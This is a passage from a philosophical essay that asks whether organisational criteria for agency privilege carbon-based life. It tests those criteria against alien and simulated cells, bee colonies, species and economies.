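Wolfe's criticism amounts to a dilemma. If organisational theorists leave matter out, their view becomes ordinary functionalism, which Wolfe sums up with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's remark that "we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". He allows that Varela was not calling for this in the 1979 passage, but finds it unclear how Varela avoids it. Wolfe thinks that this view leaves out something real, which he illustrates with Denis Diderot's eighteenth-century contrast between a living watch that senses and a watch made of gold, silver, iron or copper. If the theorists keep matter in, they must say what is distinctive about the material side of living things, and some biochauvinism returns.

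Wolfe himself would keep matter in the account, as long as the theorist does not posit a vital substance, an inner self or an absolute list of the features of life.

But there is more than one way to keep matter in. "A process and not a substance" could mean any of the following:

- **Any medium.** The relations can hold among anything at all, including the states of a computer program.
- **Any physically precarious medium.** The relations must hold among physical processes that really would run down without one another, but the material can be anything that allows this.
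- **Carbon chemistry only.** The relations must hold among reactions of carbon compounds, as they do in every cell on Earth.

Only the carbon reading requires a particular substance. The requirement for a precarious medium also concerns matter, but only how it behaves. The three readings lead to different verdicts on the cases below.

| Case | Any medium | Any physically precarious medium | Carbon chemistry only |
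|---|---|---|---|
| Cell of alien chemistry | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Simulated cell | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Self-sustaining pattern in Bittorio | Closed, but an agent only if it is also adaptive | Not an agent | Not an agent |

### A cell of alien chemistry

Imagine that a space probe finds tiny sacs whose skins and catalysts are made of silicon compounds. The catalysts make the skin, the skin holds the catalysts together, and both break down within hours unless the sac renews them. When one side starts to cool dangerously, the sac swims the other way. The sac does everything that leads organisational theorists to call a bacterium an agent.

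The carbon reading excludes a system because of an element in its molecules, which is what critics mean by privileging a substance. None of the theorists discussed here defends that reading. Even Boden, who thinks that nothing without a metabolism is alive, includes metabolism among the criteria for recognising life on other worlds and describes it as "biochemical fine-tuning" (*Alien life*, 2003).

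### A simulated cell

Suppose a program tracks every molecule in a bacterium. In the simulation, enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. If we delete the membrane, the simulated reactions soon stop. The simulated bacterium also swims towards simulated sugar when its supply runs low. On the any-medium reading, it is an agent because all the required relations hold.

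Di Paolo and Thompson say that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a model of a river's flow is not a river. This comparison does not settle the question, because some simulations have the property they simulate. For example, a program that imitates a chess player plays chess. Defenders of Di Paolo and Thompson's view need a reason to think that simulating agency, unlike simulating a chess player's moves, does not produce agency.

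A computer simulating a bacterium undergoes real decay and upkeep. In ordinary computer memory, each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit rewrites it many times a second. But the circuit rewrites whatever the memory contains, so it would also preserve the record of a dead bacterium. A living bacterium's enzymes help rebuild structures that would otherwise be lost, whereas the simulated enzymes do nothing to keep the charges in place. Di Paolo and Thompson count a process as precarious only if it would have to stop once we removed its dependence on the network, even with all the outside support that remained. The computer's physical processes do not meet this condition, because they would continue if the simulated bacterium died.

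Supporters of virtual life reply that its creatures need energy. The biologist Tom Ray built a virtual world in which strings of computer code copy themselves, compete for memory and evolve. Some became parasites, which lost their own copying instructions and used those of other strings. According to Boden, Ray and Langton both stress the need for energy, since the creatures would all vanish if we unplugged the computers. But the picture on a television screen also needs electricity. The creatures do not obtain the electricity themselves or use it to repair the memory that stores them.

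This is a principled way to distinguish the simulated cell from the real one, but it does not prove that the difference matters for agency. It also does not exclude all electronic systems. Di Paolo and Thompson say only that computers do not typically work in the required way, and they leave open whether some modelling technique could capture every aspect of autonomy.

### Bittorio and the glider

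The self-sustaining patterns in Bittorio, the ring of simulated cells, have closure, but Di Paolo and Thompson consider this kind of closure trivial. Even if the criteria for agency allow any medium, such a pattern would not be an agent unless it also regulated itself in response to threats.

On the precarious-medium reading it fails earlier, because the rules would go on operating if the pattern disappeared. Di Paolo's argument depends on counting the rules among the system's processes. Someone could object that the rules are the laws of nature in Bittorio's world. A bacterium does not maintain the laws of chemistry, and nobody counts that against it. If we count only the states of the cells as processes, each of them could well change without the others, and the pattern looks precarious after all.

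Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, provide a way to answer this. They study a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulation in which a fixed rule turns each square on or off according to its neighbours. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility by which aspects of the system are "hardwired" into its definition and which emerge and so can disintegrate without upkeep.

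A collision can destroy a glider, so the pattern is fragile, but no collision can damage the grid or the rule, which are hardwired. Much less is fixed for a bacterium. The laws of chemistry are fixed, but the bacterium has to keep making the enzymes that determine which reactions happen quickly enough to matter. The nearest thing to an enzyme in Bittorio is the rule that updates each cell, and the pattern doesn't have to make or maintain that rule. The objection therefore fails, but we had to compare what each system has to maintain to show this, because the word "precarious" alone would not have decided it.

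### Does agency need metabolism?

If a precarious medium is enough, agency may not need chemistry at all. Boden's question is about life and not agency, but her answer shows how much the word "metabolism" can cover. Boden separates three senses:

- In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy in order to exist. Virtual creatures do.
- In a stronger sense, each individual has its own supply of energy, which it spends on what it does. We take the existence of its body for granted. A robot that recharges its own battery qualifies, but a virtual creature has only a simulated supply.
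- In the strongest sense, the individual also uses energy to build and maintain its body.

Biologists normally use "metabolism" in the strongest sense, because they want to explain, among other things, how bodies come to exist and last. Boden argues that metabolism of this kind must be complex. An organism cannot create matter from nothing, so it has to assemble new molecules. It tends towards disorder, so it must keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. It does much better if it can store energy for times when none is available, but it must then convert the energy into a form it can keep and later release, and deal with the waste. Boden (1999), the published version of the paper, concludes that metabolism in this sense excludes both virtual creatures and robots without a biochemistry.

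The argument is good evidence that a self-building body needs many linked processes. It does not show that these processes must involve carbon, and they have to be biochemical only if the body consists of molecules that it must make for itself. A conclusion about agency also requires the premise that only living things act, which critics of the organisational criteria reject.

Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, argues that chemistry has no role in Thompson's own theory of cognition. Wheeler describes autopoiesis, in which a cell physically produces itself and its boundary, as autonomy plus materiality. Thompson holds that cognition requires autonomy and adaptivity, and he counts some systems as autonomous, such as the nervous system, that have no physical boundary of the kind a cell makes. A self-made physical boundary therefore seems unnecessary for cognition. Wheeler imagines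 organisms whose building blocks are autonomous but not autopoietic. They would still maintain themselves and respond to what helps or harms them, so he sees no reason to deny that they would have minds.

Thompson could reply that only autopoiesis gives a system purposes of its own, because only in an autopoietic system does each part both produce the others and result from them. Wheeler answers that autonomy already includes this mutual dependence. For example, the parts of an animal society might include ranks in a dominance hierarchy, which could sustain one another without being physical objects that make each other.

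Wheeler's argument works against anyone who insists on a membrane or on molecules, but less well against those who require precariousness. He takes his definition of autonomy from Varela's 1979 work, which did not include precariousness. His argument therefore shows that autonomy doesn't require a self-made physical boundary, but leaves open whether it requires precariousness. A nervous system, for example, has no membrane around it, but its connections and activity would decay without constant upkeep.

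Wheeler would prefer to explain what life and mind share in terms of information. He thinks genetic material can code for traits even when other causes contribute, as with Mississippi alligators, whose eggs produce females at lower temperatures and males at higher ones. The match between a triplet of genetic "letters" and an amino acid is arbitrary, in that any physical states carrying the same information could have played the same role, and the cell has separate machinery to read the triplets. Similarly, states of a driver's brain can guide her to San Jose even though she relies on road signs for much of the route. Mind would then build on a pattern already present in life, and we would not have to suppose that genes have minds.

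This theory fits the any-medium reading, because what makes something a code is the information it carries. Wheeler offers only a sketch, and it is a theory of mind, not agency. It may explain how the driver gets to San Jose, but not what makes getting there her goal. People who think an agent must be the source of its own goals will find that it leaves out the most important part of agency. Others may see an advantage in a theory that does not require self-maintenance.

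### Habits that sustain themselves

Di Paolo suggests another kind of autonomy that does not consist in making molecules. Each time a smoker lights a cigarette, she strengthens the patterns in her brain that lead her to light the next one. The habit produces the behaviour that preserves it, forming a closed loop that includes parts of her brain, her body and her surroundings. The loop is precarious because the patterns would fade if she stopped smoking for long enough.

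A habit of this kind has its own standard of success. Di Paolo observes that a habit can be bad for something else, such as the smoker's body, but never for itself. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an animal that feels strives to keep feeling, not merely to keep metabolising. If so, metabolism need not be the source of every norm, and we could describe an agent's goals without mentioning chemistry.

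The proposal helps the process defence only slightly. Every habit we know of exists in a living body, and Di Paolo says that metabolism enables the networks he describes. He has shown at most that something other than metabolism can set an agent's goals. He leaves open whether an agent could exist without metabolism to support it.

Defenders can fairly treat a smoker's habit differently from Bittorio's pattern because of how each is maintained. Smoking preserves the particular neural connections behind the habit, whereas the circuits that preserve a pattern in a computer would preserve anything else equally well. Without this difference, disqualifying the pattern because Bittorio's rules would go on operating without it might seem to disqualify the habit too, since the smoker's neurons would also go on firing without her habit.

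The proposal may also create too many agents. When the smoker goes without a cigarette, she feels a craving that tends to restore the habit before it fades. This looks a little like adaptivity, so the habit might come close to being an agent, although we would normally say that the smoker acts and the habit does not. Di Paolo accepts part of this. He writes that the agent he is when swimming is in a sense different from the agent he is when taking photographs, and he suggests that our dealings with other people help to hold one self together. He also says that we still need a better theory of how habits combine into closed networks. Until there is one, it will be hard to say how many agents a person contains.

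### Is closure "substrate-neutral"?

*A Matter of Time*, a June 2026 paper, states the process defence explicitly. It calls closure a "substrate-neutral quality" and holds that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it rebuilt its own constraints, had its own conditions of viability and could regulate itself in anticipation of change. It accepts that people still set the goals of today's machines and repair them, but attributes this to how we build them rather than to their material.

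One reason the paper gives for starting from closure is that it appears independently in many theories of life, from Rosen's diagrams to models of self-producing chemistry. The paper infers that closure is a robust feature of living things rather than an artefact of one formalism. This is reasonable, but the theorists were all studying the same organisms. Their agreement makes it more likely that closure is essential to life as we know it, and is much weaker evidence about whether silicon could support closure or whether something without closure could act.

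The other argument is about time. A diagram of which parts maintain which leaves time out, but each part of a real cell takes different lengths of time to act, wear out and be replaced. *A Matter of Time* therefore assigns each process its own time lag. It grants that formal self-reference need not take time, and bases its stronger argument on precariousness, meaning that a living constraint works for only a limited time and other processes must renew it before it fails.

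For each kind of constraint in the system, let *L* be how long the existing copies would keep working without replacement, and let *r* be how long the network takes to make a new one. The system can last only if *r* < *L* for every kind, because otherwise a constraint that the network depends on would fail before the network could replace it. The system is precarious only if every *L* is finite, because a part that lasted for ever would need no upkeep. The material affects both *L* and *r*, but neither this condition nor the definition of closure refers to carbon.

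"Substrate-neutral" should therefore not mean that any medium is sufficient. A program could reproduce all the lags and still have nothing to repair. The paper itself warns that an abstract diagram of closure does not show that a material system has it, and that we need evidence about the system's materials, timing and response to intervention. On this view, a simulated cell would describe closure without instantiating it.

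A definition can also permit other materials without any evidence that they could work. *A Matter of Time* notes that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, even with the familiar chemistry. The second premise of the process defence is well supported for modest variations, such as the different fats in archaea and bacteria, but for silicon or metal it is a plausible conjecture. Chemists might find that hardly anything except carbon compounds has suitable values of *r* and *L*. Nearly all agents would then have carbon chemistry, but for a reason that we could explain and that did not depend on a preference for living things.

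### What the defence costs

Requiring a physically precarious medium is the best way to answer the charge of privileging a substance. Under the carbon reading, the charge is correct. The any-medium reading answers it completely, but defenders then lose their reason for excluding simulated cells and must give up the claim that an agent has something physically at stake. The precarious-medium reading admits the alien cell and excludes the simulated one by the same criterion. It also avoids Wolfe's dilemma, because it keeps a role for matter without singling out the matter of living things, since flames and storms run down too.

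In exchange, defenders have to give up Varela's slogan that organisation has no connection with the physical properties of the components, and Rosen's that we can throw the matter away. They must restate their first premise as the claim that the criteria refer to relations among physical processes that would run down without one another. They should also make weaker claims against functionalism, since they agree with many functionalists that agents could be made of different materials.

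The larger problem is that defenders must explain why running down matters for *acting*. A critic may say they have merely replaced a preference for carbon with a preference for decay. This reading still excludes the crystal-collecting alien whose parts never run down, and a simulated bacterium, however well it finds its simulated food. Defenders again answer that nothing is at stake for such systems, but this persuades only those who already think an agent needs to have something at stake.

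It would be risky to support that answer by appealing to what being alive is like. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, find such an appeal in the work of Thompson and other enactivists, who build on autopoiesis to explain the mind. The appeal is roughly that we know from our own lives what it is to have purposes, and other organisms are alive as we are, so we should not assume that they lack purposes. Villalobos and Ward point out that Maturana accepted the same circular relations between organism and environment without concluding that organisms have purposes, so the relations alone do not establish the conclusion. If the conclusion also depends on our kinship with other living things, the alien cell has a weaker claim than a bacterium even though it is organised in the same way, and the defence has become biochauvinist.

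## Insect colonies, species and economies

If the organisational criteria merely tracked biology, they would admit everything alive and exclude everything else. We can test this on systems to which "alive" and "organism" are hard to apply. A honeybee colony consists of organisms but is not obviously one itself. A species also consists of organisms, and can outlast any of them by millions of years. An economy consists of people, machines and buildings, and few people would call it alive. The charge of biochauvinism is much weaker if some of these systems pass and others fail for reasons unrelated to how biological they are, and stronger if defenders have to adjust the criteria to exclude a colony or an economy.

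### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In spring, a crowded honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and within about twenty minutes they settle in a cluster, usually on a nearby branch. Several hundred scouts then search for tree cavities, and about a dozen find a suitable one, according to *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003). Each of these scouts returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster, showing other scouts where the site is. Those scouts inspect the site and may dance for it too. About an hour before the swarm leaves, scouts begin to make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35°C.

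Bee swarms consistently agree on the best site available, even though hardly any bee compares the sites. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* notes that most bees never visit a site, and that most of the rest visit only one.

Seeley and Visscher wanted to know how the scouts can tell that the swarm has decided. The scouts might wait for a consensus, in which all the dancers advertise the same site, or for a quorum, in which enough scouts have gathered at one site. To find out, they took four swarms, each with a queen and about 7,500 workers, to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. The island has almost no trees and therefore few natural nest sites. They put two nest boxes 250 metres from the swarm in different directions, and observers counted the scouts at each box every five minutes while a camera recorded the dances and microphones inside the cluster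 picked up the piping.

A consensus was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping. One swarm twice began to pipe while its dancers were almost evenly divided between the boxes. The start of piping regularly coincided with a build-up of at least 10 to 15 scouts at one box. Four swarms are enough to refute the consensus hypothesis, since even one swarm that pipes without a consensus counts against it. The evidence for a quorum is weaker because it is only a correlation, and Seeley and Visscher say only that the quorum hypothesis may be true.

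Seeley (2011) and five colleagues later studied how scouts for rival sites affect each other. A scout sometimes butts a dancer with her head and gives a brief vibration called a stop signal. One signal rarely ends a dance, but a dancer who receives several is likely to stop. The researchers offered two swarms a choice between identical boxes, and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Once piping had begun, the numbers were 185 and 210, roughly as expected if scouts signalled regardless of colour.

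Two more swarms were offered only one box. Before they decided, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms that had two boxes. Stop signals therefore seem to suppress the competition while the swarm is choosing, and to end all recruitment when it prepares to leave.

A mathematical model shows why this helps. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the process with the following equation, where *xᵢ* is the proportion of bees committed to site *i* and *xᵤ* is the proportion not committed to any site:

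d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *γᵢxᵤ* − *αᵢxᵢ* + *ρᵢxᵤxᵢ* − Σ*ⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ*

The terms on the right-hand side represent, from left to right, bees that discover the site for themselves, bees that lose interest in it, bees that join because of a dance, and bees that give up because of stop signals from rivals.

Suppose that two sites are equally good, so that *γ*, *α*, *ρ* and *β* are the same for both, and let *d* = *x₁* − *x₂* be the lead of one over the other. If we subtract one equation from the other, the discovery terms cancel. So do the stop-signal terms, because each side loses *βx₁x₂*. This leaves:

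d*d*/d*t* = (*ρxᵤ* − *α*)*d*

A small lead grows if *ρxᵤ* − *α* is positive and shrinks if it is negative. At a steady tie, with a proportion *x* of the bees on each side, the original equation gives *ρxᵤ* − *α* = *βx* − *γxᵤ*/*x*. Without stop signals, *β* is zero and the result is negative, so the swarm stays deadlocked. With stop signals, a lead can grow if they remove bees from each side faster than independent discovery adds them (*βx*² > *γxᵤ*). Seeley and his colleagues likewise concluded from their own models that stop signals solve deadlock over equal sites.

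Models of decision-making in the brain have the same structure, with groups of neurons that gather evidence for different options and inhibit one another. In the University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light*, one of the researchers describes a striking convergence between "a brain built of neurons and a swarm built of bees". This is a problem for the argument that a swarm cannot really decide because each bee only follows local rules, since each neuron also responds only to what reaches it and we still accept that people make decisions. But the comparison doesn't show that a swarm is an agent in the organisational sense, since a computer running the same equations would also choose between sites.

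### Does a colony maintain itself?

A colony seems to have closure of constraints. The queen lays the eggs that become workers. Some workers build wax comb, and others feed the larvae and the queen. The comb holds the larvae and the colony's food. Queen, workers and comb each control a process without being used up by it, but the bees die and the comb wears out, and other members have to replace them. Workers also raise new queens, so queens and workers produce each other, unlike the thermostat and heating pipes discussed earlier, which might only protect each other from frost. The colony is also precarious, since the workers die out without new eggs, and the queen and larvae starve without workers.

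The entomologist William Morton Wheeler had a similar idea in 1911, and later called insect colonies "superorganisms". *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes his comparison of an ant colony to an animal's body, in which the queen is like an egg cell and the worker castes are like different tissues. Wheeler wrote that "no further purpose of the colony can be detected than that of maintaining itself" until it can reproduce.

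Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, describe how the idea of the superorganism fell out of favour in the 1960s, when biologists came to prefer explanations in terms of genes and kinship. By their account, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived it in 1989, but as a claim about evolution. On Wilson and Sober's definition, a colony is a superorganism if natural selection acts more strongly between colonies than within them. A colony could meet this definition without itself acting, because selection could favour some colonies over others even if nothing in a colony ever responded to a threat to the whole.

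Most biologists who study how colonies work day to day explain them by self-organisation, in which complex patterns arise from many local interactions without higher-level control. Canciani and colleagues think this explanation is inadequate for honeybees. They claim that some signals in the colony regulate processes that would otherwise regulate only themselves, though they do not claim that the queen gives orders.

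Canciani and colleagues' main example is how worker bees change jobs. A worker usually nurses larvae from about 2 to 11 days old, works elsewhere in the nest until about 18 days, and then forages. One of her own hormones drives this progression and a protein delays it. Foragers also pass on a chemical that keeps younger bees from becoming foragers, so if many foragers die, younger bees soon replace them. Canciani and colleagues call all of these first-order signals, because they are tied to the workers' own development and numbers. Second-order signals come from the queen and the larvae, which don't move through these jobs themselves but give off chemicals that speed up or slow down the workers' progression. Older larvae, for example, give off a substance that keeps nurses nursing, while younger larvae give off one that turns nest workers into foragers.

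After swarming, a new bee colony takes at least three weeks to produce new workers, so most of its bees are soon too old to be typical nurses. Some former foragers then go back to nursing, and their glands that make food for larvae regrow. Canciani and colleagues suggest that second-order signals cause this change, but they do not test the idea.

The two kinds of signal are less distinct than Canciani and colleagues suggest. The number of larvae depends on how many the nurses can feed, so the larvae's signals also belong to a loop that runs through the workers. Canciani and colleagues can reply that this loop is much slower than the changes it regulates, and organisational theorists already distinguish constraints from processes by timescale. But their better evidence, which doesn't depend on how the signals are classified, comes from what happens when a queen dies. Without their queen, common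 wasps almost stop foraging, lay eggs that rarely survive, and begin to eat one another. In honeybee colonies, the foragers keep working while other bees enlarge the cells of some young larvae and feed them royal jelly, which makes them develop into queens.

### Does a colony regulate its dealings with the world?

Replacing a queen is internal repair, but the criteria for agency also require a system to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. The larvae's signals do some of this by affecting how many bees go out for food. Responses to danger are a clearer case. *Honey Bee Inhibitory Signaling Is Tuned to Threat Severity* reports that foragers gave about 8 times as many stop signals, and guards about 18 times as many, when the hornet at the nest entrance was large rather than small. Bees that received the signals did not go out to attack the hornet, and they stayed inside more when the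 threat was greater.

Ant colonies can also distinguish between threats. O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015), in *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, imitated a predator by removing ants from colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*. Taking ants from inside the nest made the colony evacuate, while taking them from the edge of the area that scouts were exploring made it withdraw into the nest. This looks like adaptivity, because the colony moved in opposite directions to get away from the danger in each case.

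Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, reach a less favourable verdict. Some biologists credit colonies with personalities because one colony may be consistently bolder than another. Japyassú and colleagues object that by this test even a simple electronic device has a personality, if copies of it consistently differ in how quickly they recover from a disturbance. They propose three requirements instead:

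- **Closure.** The structures that guide information through the group must depend on one another.
- **Decoupling.** The group's handling of information must be partly independent of the interactions between its members and of changes outside.
- **Regulation.** Some further structure must step in when the group's decision-making goes wrong.

In one assessment of seven examples of collective behaviour in ants and bees, none satisfies all three requirements of closure, decoupling and regulation. Honeybee nest choice satisfies only closure. A single ant trail does not have even closure, because it is only one constraint, like the rising air above a candle flame, although it keeps itself going by attracting ants that renew the scent.

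They credit the swarm with closure in nest choice because rival groups of scouts inhibit each other, which seems too generous. Closure requires each constraint to help maintain another, and the pink scouts do nothing to maintain the yellow ones, which would win sooner if all the pink scouts disappeared. Japyassú and colleagues have a better example in bees that collect nectar and bees that process it inside the hive, since neither group could continue for long without the other. The closure that matters is in how the colony lives from month to month rather than in how it chooses a nest.

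Their verdict on decoupling may be too strict for our purposes. In an animal, nerve signals are much faster than most of the bodily changes they coordinate. In a colony, the encounters that carry information are largely the same ones that keep the colony running, so it has no separate fast system. This may be a good reason to deny that colonies have personalities or minds. However, organisational theorists count a bacterium as an agent even though it has no nervous system, so requiring a colony to have something like one would hold it to a stricter standard.

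Regulation is harder to judge. Canciani and colleagues find it in how a colony raises and assigns workers over weeks, while Japyassú and colleagues find none in how it makes decisions over hours. These findings are compatible. One episode on Appledore Island might be an example of regulation in decision-making. A swarm had begun to pipe, but the piping stopped when storm clouds gathered, although many scouts were still visiting one box and all the dancers favoured it. The swarm may have suspended its departure because of the weather, or each scout may have stopped piping when the sky grew dark. We cannot tell which from counts of bees and sounds.

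### The hive or the bee?

Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart from Concepts*, argues that a beehive is an agent but not an organism, while a worker bee is an organism but not an agent in her own right. She defines an organism by its metabolism, which must form a single network centred on a few highly connected reactions. Each bee has such a network, but the hive does not. She defines an agent as a whole whose parts sense, process information and act to keep that whole in existence. A worker does these things mainly for the hive, even when this kills her.

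Mann compares the honeybee with the blue-banded bee, which has a similar body but forages, nests and breeds alone. She thinks the bees differ in whose survival their behaviour serves. Honeypot ants are a more striking example. Up to half of the workers store food in their swollen abdomens and spend their lives hanging from the roof of the nest to feed the others. Mann compares these workers to fat cells.

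This is good evidence that the colony has goals of its own, but not that the worker lacks agency. A soldier who values his unit above himself and dies to save it is still an agent. A worker bee steers towards flowers, feeds herself and avoids predators, so she meets the organisational conditions as well as a solitary bee does. Mann allows that workers have some of the properties of agents, but she thinks there must be one main agent. The organisational criteria do not require this, so both the hive and the bee can count as agents, just as the criteria already allow for cells within an animal that regulate their own exchanges.

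Mann's paper is also relevant to the charge of biochauvinism. She holds that an agent can persist without being metabolically alive, so on her view being an organism is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent.

### Species as individuals

Species are plainly biological, and in one sense they are also individuals. The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued for this in 1974, and the philosopher David Hull developed the idea over the next few years. On their view, a species is a particular thing that began at a certain time and place, and each tiger is part of its species in roughly the way that a cell is part of a tiger. People had usually thought of a species as a class, like gold. Anything with the right atomic structure is gold, wherever it comes from. But if animals exactly like tigers evolved on another planet, Ghiselin and Hull would say that they were not tigers, because they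 would have no ancestors in common with ours.

The thesis that species are individuals explains why a species can change completely and still be the same species, and why an extinct species cannot evolve again. It does not make a species an agent, because an individual in this sense is only a particular thing with a location and a history. Mount Everest and the French Revolution are individuals too. Barandiaran and colleagues make individuality a condition of agency in a much stronger sense, which requires the system to maintain the network of processes that distinguishes it from its surroundings.

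Okasha denies that species are agents even in the minimal sense, which requires only that a thing's behaviour have an internal cause. He counts a colony as a minimal agent when it swarms. But he thinks the immediate cause of anything that happens to a species, including extinction, is always outside the species.

The Ghiselin-Hull thesis makes Okasha's reason harder to accept. Suppose that some birds in a species come to prefer mates with a new song, and this splits the species in two. If birds are parts of their species, as the thesis holds, the cause is internal. Okasha could reply that the birds do the choosing and the species merely changes as a result. This is plausible, but then an internal cause is not enough to make something an action of the whole, and we need to know what would be.

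A species meets some of the organisational criteria but not others. It has a kind of loop, since adults produce young that become adults, and the loop is precarious, because a species that stops breeding dies out. But it fails the stricter version of closure, in which every member depends on every other. A grandchild does nothing to maintain its grandparents, even through intermediaries. More importantly, nothing in a species responds to the approach of extinction. When numbers fall, the survivors may find more food and raise more young, but if numbers fall too far, they may struggle to find mates, which speeds up the decline. Nothing in the species distinguishes a dangerous decline from a harmless one in either case.

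Natural selection can make a species better suited to its environment without regulating it. When the climate cools, for example, animals with thicker fur leave more offspring, and thicker fur becomes more common. But selection favours whatever helps some members leave more offspring than others, so it can also spread traits that make the whole species more likely to die out, such as heavy ornaments that attract mates but slow their owners down. A species therefore lacks adaptivity, and with it interactional asymmetry and norms of its own.

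Some organisational theorists explain reproduction by treating parents and offspring as parts of one self-maintaining system. On this view, the norm a salmon follows on its last journey upriver could belong to its lineage. But a lineage, like a species, does not regulate its exchanges, so the norm would belong to something that is not an agent. These theorists can accept this, just as they accept that a heart has a function without being an agent, but they could then no longer say that every norm an agent follows is its own.

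### Block and the economy of Bolivia

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines that a rich man takes control of Bolivia's economy. Economies have inputs and outputs, such as flows of credit and debt, and many internal states, such as a rate of growth. The man manipulates these so that they cause one another in the same pattern as his own mental states do. One combination of financial figures, however contrived, might correspond to his belief that it is raining, and another to his wish for an umbrella. If a mental state is only a matter of causes and effects, the economy now has the same mental states as the man, which Block thinks is obviously false.

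In 1967, Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing can feel pain if it has parts that meet the conditions for feeling pain themselves. He wanted to exclude cases such as a swarm of bees. Ned Block objects that this is arbitrary. He imagines tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like the elementary particles of ordinary matter. If you ate food made of these ships until your whole body consisted of them, you would presumably still have a mind, although many of your parts would contain minds too. A defender of organisational criteria should not exclude colonies or economies merely because their parts are agents.

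The criteria give a better reason to exclude the manipulated economy. The rich man imposes the pattern from outside, and it does nothing to keep the economy going. A combination of figures representing his wish for an umbrella might ruin half the firms in the country. The economy therefore has no stake in what it supposedly wants. Block was writing about minds, not agency, but his example shows how the two approaches differ. A functionalist asks whether the economy has the right pattern of causes and effects, while an organisational theorist also asks whether that pattern sustains the economy.

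### Do economies sustain themselves?

An ordinary economy is much more plausibly self-sustaining. Kauffman and the computer scientist Wim Hordijk have compared economies to autocatalytic sets, the networks of molecules with catalytic closure that Kauffman introduced to explain the origin of life. In Hordijk's *Autocatalytic Sets* (2013), goods correspond to molecules, methods of production to reactions, and raw materials to the food that comes from outside. A hammer works like a catalyst because it speeds up the making of a table without becoming part of it.

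Hordijk, Kauffman and the economist Roger Koppl later modelled an economy in which new goods arise from combinations of old ones, and some goods help to produce others. They found that self-sustaining sets were likely to appear. This suggests that economies can easily come to sustain themselves, but a property that arises so easily is unlikely to be enough for agency. The sets also have only catalytic closure, which Rubin and colleagues consider weaker than organisational closure.

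Real economies may meet the stricter definition too. A steel mill needs machine tools, and a factory needs steel to make machine tools. A lathe shapes thousands of parts before it wears out, so it is a constraint on the shaping of each part, and other factories eventually have to produce its replacement. The members of this network therefore produce one another, rather than merely protecting one another from damage. The network is also precarious, since machines rust and people retire. Closure and precariousness would therefore be poor criteria for a biochauvinist who wanted to exclude whatever is not alive.

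An economy has more trouble meeting the adaptivity criterion. Prices are the most obvious candidate for a regulator. If steel runs short, its price rises, and firms make more steel or use less. But prices respond to what people will pay, not to whether the economy is in danger. In a financial panic, falling prices cause people to sell, which makes prices fall further. When a fish species becomes scarce, its price may rise enough to make catching the last of them worthwhile. Price changes sometimes protect the whole system and sometimes make the problem worse, and nothing in the price system distinguishes these cases.

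A central bank is a stronger candidate, because it monitors the whole economy and acts to keep it from collapsing. Governments similarly control trade with other countries. Someone who denies that an economy regulates itself must therefore treat these institutions as outside it, and we might suspect that they chose that boundary to reach the conclusion they wanted.

Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, makes a general objection of this sort. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a cat that moves her kitten closer to keep it warm. The kitten benefits but is not acting, because the movement comes from its mother. Cummins points out that if the system is the whole family, the movement comes from inside the system and serves one of its needs, so the family seems to be an agent. He concludes that all three of their conditions for agency depend on how an observer frames the situation.

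But Cummins admits that a family of cats may not be a self-maintaining system. One reply to his objection, then, is that a boundary has to enclose processes that depend on one another, so we cannot draw it wherever we like. By this rule, the economy and the state belong together, because taxes fund the state and firms rely on the courts, money and roads that it maintains. A country is therefore a better candidate for agency than its economy. The world economy has no central bank or government, so it lacks even the regulation that a state provides.

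### Firms and states

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit instead require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act when the two do not match. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. The agent must also be reasonably rational, for example by not accepting contradictory claims. A group can meet these conditions if it has a suitable way of forming judgements.

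This is harder than it sounds. Suppose three directors vote on whether to build a factory.

| | Will demand grow? | If demand grows, should we build? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. Majorities accept that demand will grow and that the firm should build if it does, but a majority also rejects building. List and Pettit proved more generally in 2002 that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it lets each person hold any consistent set of views, counts everyone equally, and settles each question in the same way from people's answers to that question alone.

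A board can solve the problem by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It will then decide to build, although most of its members think it should not. List and Pettit argue from such cases that a group's judgements are not simply the sum of its members' judgements, and that some groups are therefore agents in their own right. An economy has no such procedure for forming judgements, so List and Pettit would count it as an agent only if something like a government made judgements on its behalf.

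A group can be rational without maintaining itself. A jury that meets for one afternoon to award a prize may reason well, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence and has no stake in who wins. List and Pettit can count it as an agent, while organisational theorists cannot. A firm is harder to classify. It monitors its finances, changes what it sells, and goes bankrupt if it fails, so it regulates its exchanges in response to a threat to its existence. But it buys most of its machinery and hires people whom others raised and trained, so the network of things that produce one another usually extends beyond the firm.

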